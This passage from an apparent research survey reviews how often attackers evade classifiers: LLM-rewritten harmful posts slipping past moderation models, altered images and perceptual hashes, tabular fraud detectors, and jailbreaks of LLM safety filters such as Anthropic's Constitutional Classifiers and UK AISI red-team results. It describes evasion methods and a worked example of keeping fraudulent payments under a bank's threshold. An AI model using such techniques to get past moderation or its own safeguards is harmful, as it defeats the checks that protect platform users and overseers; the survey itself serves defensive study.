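The seven large models missed an average of 38.4% of the posts before rewriting and 80.3% after it. The second figure includes posts that the models had missed from the start. If they still missed all of those after rewriting, the attack success rate among the posts they had initially caught was about 68%, since (80.3 − 38.4) / (100 − 38.4) = 0.68. The 38.4% figure is high because every post in the collection had already evaded one moderation system, so the posts were not typical of daily uploads.

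The true rate could be higher or lower than 80.3%, although Jian and colleagues call that figure a conservative estimate. When people checked some of the counted successes, they judged about 16% to be harmless, so the figure may be too high. But they also found harm in 77% of the rewrites that had passed the moderator but that the automatic judge had rejected as too garbled, so it may instead be too low.

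Evasion rates depended heavily on which model the attacker used to rewrite the posts. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 37.1% of the original posts and 73.0% after the main rewriting model had changed them. With a weaker rewriter, Qwen3-32B, the rate was only 39.9%. With GPT-5.5 it was 12.3%, mostly because GPT-5.5 refused to help, cleaned up the posts or replied with warnings.

Yang and colleagues scattered a short harmful sentence through a friendly review and used layout and formatting to make the harmful words stand out to a reader. They tested thirteen moderation tools, including open models and live services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a single-attempt test of ten of the tools, eight caught less than 6% of the disguised sentences in every category of harm. Microsoft's service did best, catching 12% to 17%, compared with 61% to 89% of the same kinds of sentence when they stood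 alone. In a user study, 92% of participants could identify the harmful message.

This attack also has no limit on editing, and most of the text in each post was harmless. Older attacks that change individual characters or words succeeded much less often in the same study. Only 8% to 10% of sentences edited that way got past GPT-4o, which had already missed up to 11% of the unedited ones, depending on the category. A moderator that resists misspellings can therefore still be easy to evade by rearranging the message.

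Both studies used the researchers' own instructions or settings. A platform that has tuned its prompts and thresholds might do better, or worse if it loosened them to avoid annoying its users.

### Altered pictures

The best current figures for images come from *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026), which tested live services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google on 1,000 pornographic images. The paper applied the same few filters, such as blurring, noise and changes of colour, to every image rather than searching for the best change to each one. Each service flagged over 90% of the images before they were altered. The paper counted only those flagged images, so its figures are attack success rates as defined earlier.

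The most effective fixed colour change got 44% of the flagged images past Amazon's service, 8% past OpenAI's and 6% past Google's. Two other colour changes never got more than about 4% past any of them. Random black and white specks got 46% past Amazon's service and just over 30% past each of the other two when the altered image had to score at least 0.6 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

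Random noise is a poor way to find small adversarial changes, as the linear example showed, but these specks were easy to see. When the altered images didn't have to stay similar to the originals, at least one strength of noise changed OpenAI's decision on more than 99% of them, though some were probably too damaged to be worth posting. The comparison between companies is also rough, because Amazon and Google don't return a simple yes or no. Alecci and colleagues counted any warning label from Amazon as a flag, but counted Google's rating only if it was at least "likely" to be explicit.

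The evasion rate also varied with the type of image. The colour change that got 8% of the pornographic images past OpenAI's service worked on 21% of flagged memes and 35% of flagged images from a mixed set of sexual, violent and self-harm content.

Harmful text can also be hidden in images. For *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gathered or generated 1,700 images containing harmful messages that people could read but software might not, for example because the letters were tiny, partly covered or formed by the trees in a landscape. At least two of three annotators had to be able to read each message. When asked to moderate the images, the models tested judged between 84.5% and 98.6% of them safe. GPT-5 did worst, and copied out the hidden text in only 22% of cases. The study didn't test the same messages in plain lettering, so it isn't clear how many the models would have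 missed anyway.

### Matching known images

The platform checks uploads against the list of known images using a perceptual hash rather than a classifier. The hash is a short fingerprint computed so that similar-looking pictures get similar fingerprints. Searching for exact copies would miss a picture saved in another format, because that changes the file. Suppose each fingerprint has 64 bits and the platform treats two images as the same if no more than 10 bits differ. Someone who wants to repost a listed image has to alter it until at least 11 bits change, while keeping it recognisable.

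In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) got more than 99.9% of images past perceptual hash matching in a black-box test while preserving the images' content. They were studying proposals to scan images on people's own phones before encryption, so this laboratory result doesn't measure how often a running service is evaded.

The platform could accept more differing bits, but this would cause more false matches. Suppose two unrelated images have a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching. A platform that checks a billion uploads against a million listed images makes 10¹⁵ comparisons and can expect 1,000 false matches. If a looser rule makes a chance match 100 times as likely, the platform can expect 100,000.

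A hash matcher checks an image's fingerprint against a list of fingerprints from known forbidden images. It can't catch a new forbidden image, however blatant, and it may match a harmless one that happens to have a similar fingerprint. A classifier can recognise images it has never seen, but a trick that fools it on one image often works on many others. When a platform finds an altered copy of a listed image, it can add that copy's fingerprint to the list within minutes, although this doesn't help against the next alteration. Fixing a classifier usually means retraining it, which may also help against similar attacks.

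### Small and large moderation models

Three of the recent studies tested smaller and larger models under the same attack.

| Study | Smaller model | Share that got past | Larger model | Share that got past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues, rewritten posts | Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | Qwen3-8B | 91.2% |
| Jian and colleagues, rewritten posts | Small models (average) | 91.2% | Seven large models (average) | 80.3% |
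| Yang and colleagues, edited characters | ShieldGemma 2B | 62.3% | ShieldGemma 9B | 38.2% |
| Li and colleagues, text hidden in images | Qwen3-VL 8B | 91.9% | Qwen3-VL 235B | 90.4% |

The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The larger model does better in all four rows, but two of the gaps are tiny and the other two are hard to interpret.

Jian and colleagues report how many unaltered posts the large models missed but not how many the small ones did, and the small ones may have missed more. The gap between small and large models also came mostly from abuse. Rewritten abuse got past the small models 95% of the time and the large ones 63% of the time, while rewritten pornography got past them 93% and 92% of the time. The large models also come from different companies and differ in much besides size.

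The two ShieldGemma models belong to the same family of open moderation models from Google, so the comparison between them is cleaner. But the larger one missed 25% to 55% of the sentences, depending on the category, before anyone edited them. The editing may have added very few misses, in which case the gap between the models mainly reflects how well each one recognises unedited harmful text.

In the image test, a model with almost thirty times as many parameters did barely any better. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the component that converts a picture into numbers for the language model. If that component loses the hidden words, a larger language model can't detect them either. They didn't test different versions of the component, so this is a plausible guess.

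### Harmless posts that look forbidden

A moderation classifier can also fail by blocking harmless text. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to the nine insults, Perspective still gave them scores between 65% and 84%. Gröndahl and colleagues found that adding a swear word to "You are great" raised its score from 0.03 to 0.82. Four of the hate-speech classifiers they rebuilt also labelled 60% to 77% of offensive but non-hateful tweets as hate speech. A fifth made this mistake much less often, but only because over 40% of the words were missing from its vocabulary and it counted unknown words as evidence that a tweet wasn't hateful.

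Commercial moderation services still miss hateful posts and flag harmless ones. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five of these services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They missed coded hate speech, and flagged posts that argued against hatred or in which members of a group reclaimed a slur. These were ordinary posts, so the results aren't attack rates, but they suggest how someone could write a harmless post that a classifier would block. An attacker has less use for this than for evading a classifier, since it is hard to alter another person's post before the platform checks it.

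The more common danger is that a platform blocks harmless posts while trying to stop evasion. Li and colleagues trained a model on half of their images, together with ordinary safe ones, and tested it on the other half. The share of harmful images it let through fell from 95.0% to 13.5%, but the share of safe images it blocked rose from 1.6% to 8.2%. On a platform with a million harmless images a day, it would wrongly block 82,000 instead of 16,000. The model became only slightly better at reading the hidden text, so Li and colleagues suspected that it had learned what such pictures tend to look like. It might do much worse against a new style of disguise.

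Training on ordinary examples doesn't seem to make classifiers harder to evade. Jian and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform, none of which the attacking model had rewritten. The share of rewritten posts that got through rose or fell by no more than about three percentage points. The researchers didn't measure how many harmless posts any of their classifiers would have blocked.

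### What reviewers and later reports would change

*Not-in-Perspective* reports that Google, in its code repository for Perspective, advised against using the tool for automated moderation because the models make too many errors. The New York Times planned to use it to flag comments for human moderators. In a system like that, an evasion succeeds only if the moderators miss it too.

Later detection can greatly reduce the number of forbidden posts that stay online, although the removed posts have already reached readers. Suppose 80% of 1,000 forbidden posts get past a classifier, users report half of those, and reviewers remove every reported post. Then 400 remain, so the failure rate for the whole system is 40% instead of 80%. The 5,002 posts that Jian and colleagues collected show that users do report some evasions, but there is no count of unreported ones.

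Like Evtimov and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues suggest cutting users off after several failed attempts. This would hinder the rewriting attack, which worked on groups of up to 25 posts over twelve rounds, so it could need about 300 submissions. The attack also used the moderator's stated reason for each decision, which a platform needn't reveal. But an attacker can practise on a different model first. When Jian and colleagues took rewrites tuned against one of three leading models and sent them unchanged to the other two, between 49% and 55% got through. Some attacks also need few attempts. Yang and colleagues brought detection below 1% with at most three per message.

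## How often can fraud detectors be evaded?

In published tests, attackers have got from almost none to all of their frauds past a detector. Only one of these tests used a live system, where 6 of 44 altered frauds got through. Much of this variation comes from how many of the detector's features the attacker can change. A real fraudster controls only a few, but many researchers have let their attackers change all of them.

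### How a detector scores a payment

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a fraud detector. Each payment arrives with raw features, such as the amount, the card brand and the merchant's country. The system adds others computed from the history of the card and the payment terminal. Hand-written rules and a trained classifier then use all these features to assess the payment. The riskiest payments go to human investigators, who see only a small share of the total.

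The classifier estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and the company chooses the threshold above which it treats the payment as fraud. The European card data used in *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contain only 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, so a model that passed every payment would be 99.8% accurate. A model trained on such data gives nearly every payment a low probability of fraud, so companies often set the threshold far below 50%.

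Many fraud classifiers are ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount is over $500, to reach a score. A random forest trains many trees on random parts of the data and combines their votes. Gradient boosting, which XGBoost uses, adds trees one at a time so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Trees suit tabular data because they can test a dollar amount and then a country without putting the two on a common scale. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *FraudBench* that neural networks still don't consistently beat trees on tabular data.

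Trees also prevent attackers from using gradients, their usual tool. Lowering a payment from $800 to $790 doesn't change a tree's score unless one of its splits has a cut-off between the two amounts. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has to send queries or transfer an attack from another model. This makes trees more awkward to attack, though they may still be easy to fool.

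### What a fraudster can change

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts the constraints on tabular data into four kinds. Some features are immutable, such as a borrower's credit record. Some have bounds, so a payment can't be negative. Each feature has a data type, so a card can be a Visa or a Mastercard but not a mix of the two. Some features also depend on each other. For example, a loan's monthly instalment follows from the amount, interest rate and term, and a lender's software can reject an application where these don't agree.

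Fok and colleagues attacked a logistic regression, a simple linear model, without such limits and with full access to its parameters. The share of frauds it caught fell from 92% to 56%, an attack success rate of about 39%. But 28 of the 30 features in this dataset are statistical mixtures of the original fields, which the publisher used to protect customers' privacy. The attack shifted every one of these mixtures by 2.2, which no thief can do. In the one altered payment that the paper prints in full, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time moved by about two seconds.

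The 39% is also oddly low for an attacker with so much freedom. Fok and colleagues found that shifts larger than 2.2 did no further damage, but in a linear model a larger shift in the right direction should keep lowering the score until every fraud evades detection. The attack may have failed to find a gradient for the frauds the model was most certain about.

Changes to a payment don't need to be as hard to notice as changes to an image. Lunghi and colleagues argue that a fraudster needn't hide them from people who will probably never see the payment. But the changes can leave too little profit to justify using a stolen card, as when a theft is cut from $1,500 to $15.

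### The largest theft that gets through

Suppose a bank gives each payment the score

*s* = −5 + 0.004*a* + *n* + 0.8*d*

where *a* is the amount in dollars, *n* is 1 at night and 0 by day, and *d* is 1 if the card has never been used on that device before. The probability of fraud is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The bank blocks a payment if *s* is above −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 20%. The thief has a stolen card number and their own device, so *d* is always 1. They can choose only the amount and the time.

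A payment of $1,500 at three in the morning scores −5 + 6 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8, a 94% probability of fraud. To get through at night, the thief must keep 0.004*a* at or below 1.8, which allows $450. By day the limit on that term is 2.8, which allows $700. Image researchers would consider a cut from $1,500 to $700 an enormous perturbation, but it costs the thief only $800.

So far, the thief can take $700 ten times. The bank could prevent this by adding 0.002*h* to the score, where *h* is the amount spent on the card in the previous 24 hours. The first theft could still be $700, but it would add 1.4 to the score of the next one, which could then be only $350. The third could be $175, and each later theft could be half the size of the previous one. The total would stay below $1,400 however many payments the thief made in a day.

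The cardholder's own shopping also counts towards *h*, and the thief can't see it. If the cardholder has already spent $400 that day, the limit for the first theft is $500, so an attempt at $700 fails and the thief may lose the card. The thief can also wait 24 hours for *h* to return to zero, but by then the cardholder may have noticed the first theft.

### What attackers achieved in experiments

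In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony trained XGBoost on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, treating the risky ones as frauds. The model caught 82 of these in the test data. The researchers then used three black-box attacks to try to get those 82 accepted. At first every attempt failed, because the attacks stopped as soon as the risk score fell below 50%, while the model's threshold for rejection was 19.2%. When the researchers set the attacks to use the model's threshold, all three succeeded every time.

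They still did so when the attacker had to use realistic values and leave four of the 20 fields alone, including age and credit history. One application went through after the attacker changed only the status of the applicant's bank account. Unlike Lunghi's team, Cartella and colleagues assumed that an investigator might review the data. When they steered one of the attacks away from the fields that an investigator would probably check, it changed those fields 214 times instead of 592.

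An attacker who can't alter a customer's past purchases may still be able to add new ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) tests attacks on neural networks that read a customer's purchases in order, using data from three financial institutions. The networks predicted age, loan default or whether the customer would leave, rather than fraud. In the loan-default data, where histories averaged 268 purchases, the most effective attack added six more to the end. It changed 86% of predictions when the attacker had the model itself, 56% when the attacker used a substitute of the same design trained on other data, and 36% when the substitute had a different design.

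These are shares of all predictions, including ones that were wrong before the attack. In a test on the age data, cheap purchases worked about as well as expensive ones, so the attack needn't cost much. A separate detector trained to recognise the added purchases spotted them almost perfectly, but Fursov and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to evade it.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran a white-box attack on five neural network designs and counted only altered records that obeyed the dataset's rules. On records from the lending company Lending Club, one design caught 69.5% of bad loans before the attack and 7.9% after it, an attack success rate of 89%. Another caught 66.4% before and 53.6% after, a rate of 19%. On malware, none of the five lost more than two percentage points. On traffic from hijacked computers, two designs lost nothing and one fell from 96% to zero.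 None of the datasets contained card payments.

The attack by Lunghi and colleagues is closer to real card fraud. Their attacker has no copy of the model and no training data, and learns only whether each payment goes through. A program chooses the payments by reinforcement learning, trying things out and repeating what earns a reward. In one test on simulated payments, the attacker could set the features of the payment itself but not those computed from payment history. A random forest missed 24% of the first 300 frauds and 28% of the first 4,000. A neural network missed 80% and 97%.

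Before the attack, the forest caught 82% of ordinary frauds and the neural network caught 81%. The attack added little to the 18% that the forest already missed. The forest did worse on the European card data. With a quarter of the features fixed and another half hidden, 64% of 4,000 frauds got past it and 96% got past the neural network. Lunghi and colleagues had to choose the fixed and hidden features at random, though, because only the company that supplied the data knows what the features mean.

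### How much realistic limits reduce success

When an attack fails under realistic limits, the model may be robust, or the attack may be producing records that break those limits. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, one network caught 68.3% of bad loans, and two older gradient attacks left that figure unchanged. A new version that repaired the record after each step lowered it to 0.2%.

Zeng and colleagues ran one attack on the same neural networks in several ways. They counted how many decisions changed while the record stayed valid, and averaged the results over three runs.

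| Dataset | Attack ignores the rules, invalid records discarded | Attack repairs records as it goes | Repairs, and can't touch fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Lending Club (loans) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |

The best evidence on fraud comes from the online payments. The test set had about 11,800 payments, about 400 of them fraudulent, and a realistic attacker changed the decision on about four. The model's score for ranking frauds above honest payments, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.433 to 0.075 when the attacker could change anything, but only to 0.412 under the full set of limits.

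The limits gave no protection on the loans. Zeng and colleagues explain that protection depends on whether the model relies on fields that the attacker controls. A borrower reports their own income and chooses the loan's amount, purpose and term. The count rose when the attack had to leave fixed fields alone, probably because it no longer spoiled records by changing those fields. The share of valid records rose from 78% to 100%.

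The fall on the online payments probably makes such a detector look safer than it is, because the attack could change each feature by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues call this a stress test, not a model of what an attack costs. The thief in the worked example cut the payment by more than half.

The loan figures may instead be too high. A borrower who asks for less money may be more likely to repay it, in which case the new decision is correct and the altered application isn't an adversarial example. Stolen cards don't raise this problem, because using one is fraud whatever the amount.

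### Live systems

Cartella and colleagues also attacked a fraud detector that was in use. They used a substitute model to prepare 44 altered frauds, then submitted them to the detector. The risk score fell for 35 of them, and the system accepted six of the 44 (13.6%) without a human check. With so few attempts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 27%. They thought they could raise the rate by aiming for a lower score on the substitute. They kept all details of the system confidential, so we can't tell how typical it was.

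Published success rates from banks or payment companies red-teaming their own fraud detectors are hard to find. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) found few attacks on fraud detectors of any kind, and called for more effort to make fraud data available.

Payment records show how people try to get past these systems. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), which presents a model trained on payment histories, examined 2,880 histories that included evasion, legitimate behaviour that resembled it, and accounts built up with routine-looking activity before being misused. In a cluster of mostly evasion-type histories, the typical gap before a retry was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours elsewhere, and 95.6% of retries were at the same merchant. In one history, the payer changed the card after one rejection and both the card and the device after another, and succeeded 120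 seconds after the first attempt.

As with the phishing pages, this didn't require computing a gradient. The histories were selected examples, so they can't show how often such attempts succeed. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) gives the same counts for a different model and appears to use the same data.

### Limited attempts, hidden features and late labels

A card thief can't send practice queries, since every query is a payment and a rejection may get the card blocked. If each rejection got one card blocked, the first 300 attempts in the simulation would have used up 228 cards against the random forest and 60 against the neural network. At the success rate seen against the live system, a thief would need about seven cards for each success. A gang with thousands of card numbers may accept that. The payer who changed cards twice in two minutes kept the same internet address, so a limit on attempts per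 merchant or address might have stopped them, while a limit per card wouldn't have.

In the simulation, being unable to change features hindered the attacker more than being unable to see them. The forest let through 75% of 4,000 frauds when the attacker could set every feature, and 28% when the attacker couldn't change the history features. Seeing those features didn't help, which Lunghi and colleagues attribute to their simulator creating customers and terminals independently. On the European card data, where the features are related, seeing more of the unchangeable features slightly raised the attacker's success rate against the forest, from 64% to 69%. Neither restriction protected the neural network. In the simulation, the share of frauds it let through rose from 89% to 97%, perhaps because the attacker had fewer features to experiment with.

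Late labels mostly help the fraudster. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder complains, while the thief knows within seconds whether it went through. If complaints take 30 days and the bank retrains its model every week, a trick that works today can keep working for up to 37 days before the bank trains the model on a correctly labeled example. The bank can react sooner if somebody spots the pattern and adds a rule by hand.

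Retraining a fraud detector hinders fraudsters, because a trick that beat the old model may fail against the new one. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that retraining happens fast enough to block an attack, given how quickly a program can submit payments. Their neural network detector was already letting most frauds through within the first 300 attempts.

### Does a larger model help?

None of these experiments varied model size alone. The closest comparison is between tree ensembles and foundation models for tables, which are large models trained on many synthetic tables. These models can classify the rows of a new table from labelled examples without further training.

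Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with an attack that obeyed the rules of each table. They reported the share of bad loans and phishing links that each model caught before and after the attack, which gives these attack success rates:

| Model | Bad loans | Phishing links |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 57% | 50% |
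| XGBoost | 85% | 83% |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 85% | 74% |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 83% | 79% |
| STG (neural network trained for one task) | 20% | 39% |

The foundation models did about as well as XGBoost on loans and somewhat better on phishing links, but the random forest and STG beat them on both. The tree ensembles may look stronger than they are, because the half of the attack that follows gradients doesn't work on them. STG had no such advantage and still did best, so the design of a model seems to matter more than its size. Giving the foundation models 10,000 labelled examples instead of 1,000 mostly made little difference, but it made TabPFNv2 much easier to fool on loans.

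A newer comparison, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026), also found no consistent order among TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost. It tested them on two sets of network traffic and subtracted the success rate of random noise from that of the attack. On traffic from smart devices, this difference peaked at between 51 and 54 percentage points for all three models. The peak came at a perturbation budget of 0.1 for XGBoost, 0.3 for TabPFN-2.5 and 0.5 for TabICL, which favours the foundation models. On the other set, the difference for TabICL peaked at a budget of only 0.05, and at 0.5 random noise fooled it almost as often as the attack did. The attacker could change every feature, whether or not the result could occur in real traffic.

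Foundation models for tables also depend on the labelled examples they receive with each task. After Nassiri and colleagues tampered with 10 of 2,000 examples, the models classified at least 96% of attacks carrying a chosen mark as harmless. XGBoost was unaffected, but only because they had trained it on clean data. Tampering with examples is poisoning rather than evasion, but evasion can lead to poisoning, because a fraud that the detector misses may later become an example labelled "genuine". A few such mistakes seem to do little harm. With 5% of labels wrong, both foundation models stayed above 99% accuracy on one of the traffic datasets. With 20% wrong, TabPFN-2.5 was still at 99%, but TabICL had fallen to 88%.

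## How often do red teams get past the safety filters on language models?

Skilled red teams get past nearly every safety filter if they keep trying, but very few of their attempts succeed against the best-defended systems. The British government's testers have broken the safeguards of every system they have examined. However, red teamers who attacked one recent filter about 198,000 times found only one serious weakness.

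### What a safety filter checks

Developers usually train a chatbot to refuse forbidden requests, and some add a safety filter, which is a separate classifier. An input filter checks the request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the reply. To get a forbidden answer, an attacker needs a prompt that passes the input filter, makes the model comply, and produces a reply that passes the output filter. Such a prompt is called a jailbreak.

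Users see a reply while the model is still writing it, so an output filter can't wait until the reply is finished to check it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that estimates, after every token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. The filter cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold.

Sharma's team works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team's filters are language models trained on examples that another model wrote from a list of rules called the "constitution". The rules for chemical weapons forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals, but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. The allowed topics matter because a filter trained only on forbidden examples may block anything that mentions a chemical.

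People who attack these filters usually rewrite the whole request, because they can use any wording that gets a useful reply, whereas an image attacker has a particular picture to disguise. Small optimised changes are also hard to find in text, because replacing one word can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that one well-known gradient attack takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise 20 tokens. Expert humans still regularly do better by trial and error.

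The freedom to rewrite requests makes it hard to define a successful attack. A request that has been rewritten often enough may no longer ask for anything dangerous, whereas an adversarial example keeps its true label. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared each reply with replies from a model that had no safety training. They used a language model to list the important details in the unprotected replies, and counted an attack as successful if its reply scored at least half as many points for those details as the unprotected replies did on average.

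Even so, many of the highest-scoring attacks exploited the grading more than the filter. They drew replies that earned points but would have been much less useful to a criminal than replies from an unprotected model. When Sharma and colleagues reran a tenth of the red teamers' prompts on the model without safety training, only about 16% succeeded, probably because the red teamers had changed the questions so much.

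On the same prompts, ordinary safety training lowered the success rate from about 16% to 14%. Adding an input filter lowered it to 2%, and adding an output filter as well lowered it to 0.5%. That 0.5% of all prompts equals about 4% of the number that worked on the safety-trained model without filters.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues were mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them. Suppose a process has ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). With a universal jailbreak they aren't independent, because one strategy works for nearly every step.

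For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding security flaws. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

No tester succeeded. They submitted 113 reports, nine of which contained answers to more than six questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no tester got answers to more than six across all their reports. The questions differed greatly in difficulty, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result. More than 30 reports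 contained an answer to the easiest question, and only four contained an answer to the hardest.

One report seemed to answer everything, but this was due to a software error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged a reply. Evtimov and colleagues found the same kind of problem at Microsoft, where many weaknesses were in the code around the models.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocked everything would never let an attack through, so a low attack success rate means little without the refusal rate. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, a later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more than the same model without filters. It also cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

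Those jailbreaks were a fixed set, whereas people can adapt their attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic put a filtered model online and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the work, no participant got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

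The failure rate for the same week varies widely depending on what is counted. Four people succeeded, which is 1.2% of the 339 who had answered at least one question but 0.03% of the 13,960 who tried the demonstration. The 339 sent over 300,000 messages, so about one message in 75,000 led to a complete set of answers. The system also failed the yes-or-no test of whether it could be broken within a week.

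The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could normally have updated them and investigated users who kept triggering them.

### One weakness in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report further tests of the older design and of three replacements. The older system had separate input and output filters. The first replacement was a single filter that judged the reply together with the request, since some replies look harmless on their own. It needed about 50% more compute, so the team then put a filter that needed less in front of a more accurate one.

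This two-stage filter saves money because the cheap filter only selects suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, for the accurate filter to check and refuses nothing itself. Its false alarms therefore use some extra computing but don't annoy users. The final system replaced the cheap filter with a linear probe, a linear classifier that uses numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing its reply. For a month, the system ran alongside the live service on real traffic without blocking anything. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

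For all four systems, red teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues report the vulnerability discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. The intervals in the last column are calculated from their counts.

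| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

These are Poisson intervals, which suit counts of rare events that happen independently at a steady average rate. They exclude any rate that would make the observed count surprisingly low or high. For the final system, the upper end is an average of 5.6 weaknesses per 198,000 attempts. If that were the true average, red teamers would find at most one weakness in that many attempts only 2.5% of the time.

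Together, the testers found 21 weaknesses in 1,688,000 attempts, or 0.012 per thousand, a rate that lies inside all four intervals in the table. This overlap doesn't prove that the systems are equally strong, but a direct comparison of the older and final systems doesn't rule out luck. If the two were equally weak, the final one would have had at most one of their 14 combined weaknesses about 15% of the time.

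The evidence for the newer designs is slightly stronger when their results are combined. Red teams found eight weaknesses in them in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older system. If the newer designs were as easy to break as the older one, a difference at least this large in their favour would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. The counts are too small to show that the final system is harder to break than the other two replacements.

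The intervals understate the true uncertainty because red teamers' attempts aren't independent. One person may send thousands of variations on the same idea, which tend to fail or succeed together. Finding one weakness also makes the next easier to find, so a single skilled tester could account for a large share of the successes. On the final system, testers sent 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every half minute, so they are unlikely to have thought hard about each one.

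The test conditions also changed. The filters protected different Claude models, and four of the eight questions were replaced before the two-stage test. From then on, testers could see the old questions with their marking schemes, and the top reward was $35,000. Both changes should have helped them. But attempts no longer used up credits. If testers sent careless attempts more often as a result, the rate per thousand would have fallen even if the filter was no stronger.

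Red teamers found four jailbreaks in the older system that got answers to all eight questions, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one such jailbreak in the single-filter system, after 100 hours. In the final system, they found one high-risk weakness after 30 hours, but it didn't get answers to every question.

Participants in the reward scheme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter either. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the scheme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools, but the footnote doesn't cover the final system. Reward schemes attract many people of mixed ability, so the participants' failure to find one is partly due to who took part.

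A jailbreak that gets past the filters may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that had worked on the older filters to a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. The team was worried by the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

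### Does a filter need to be large?

Anthropic's evidence on whether larger filters work better is mixed. Sharma and colleagues trained filters from models of five sizes in the same family, with the same training data and settings, and the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks at the same false-alarm rate. They tested every filter on a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who adapted to each filter might have narrowed or widened the gap.

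Cunningham and colleagues compared the linear probe with two separate filters on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming. The small filter came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one from a model about a third of that size. They set the thresholds so that all three refused 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the extra-small filter and slightly more than the small one.

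The probe needs very little computing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate filter with four billion parameters would take about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. But the probe in the comparison read the internal values of Claude Sonnet 4, so it relied on a large model that was already running.

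Combining the probe with the small filter worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two separate filters. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the small filter's, so each caught attacks that the other missed. The margin may be somewhat overstated, because the team chose the weights for each combination on the same data it used for the test. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

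### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarizes two years of testing by this government body, whose red team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

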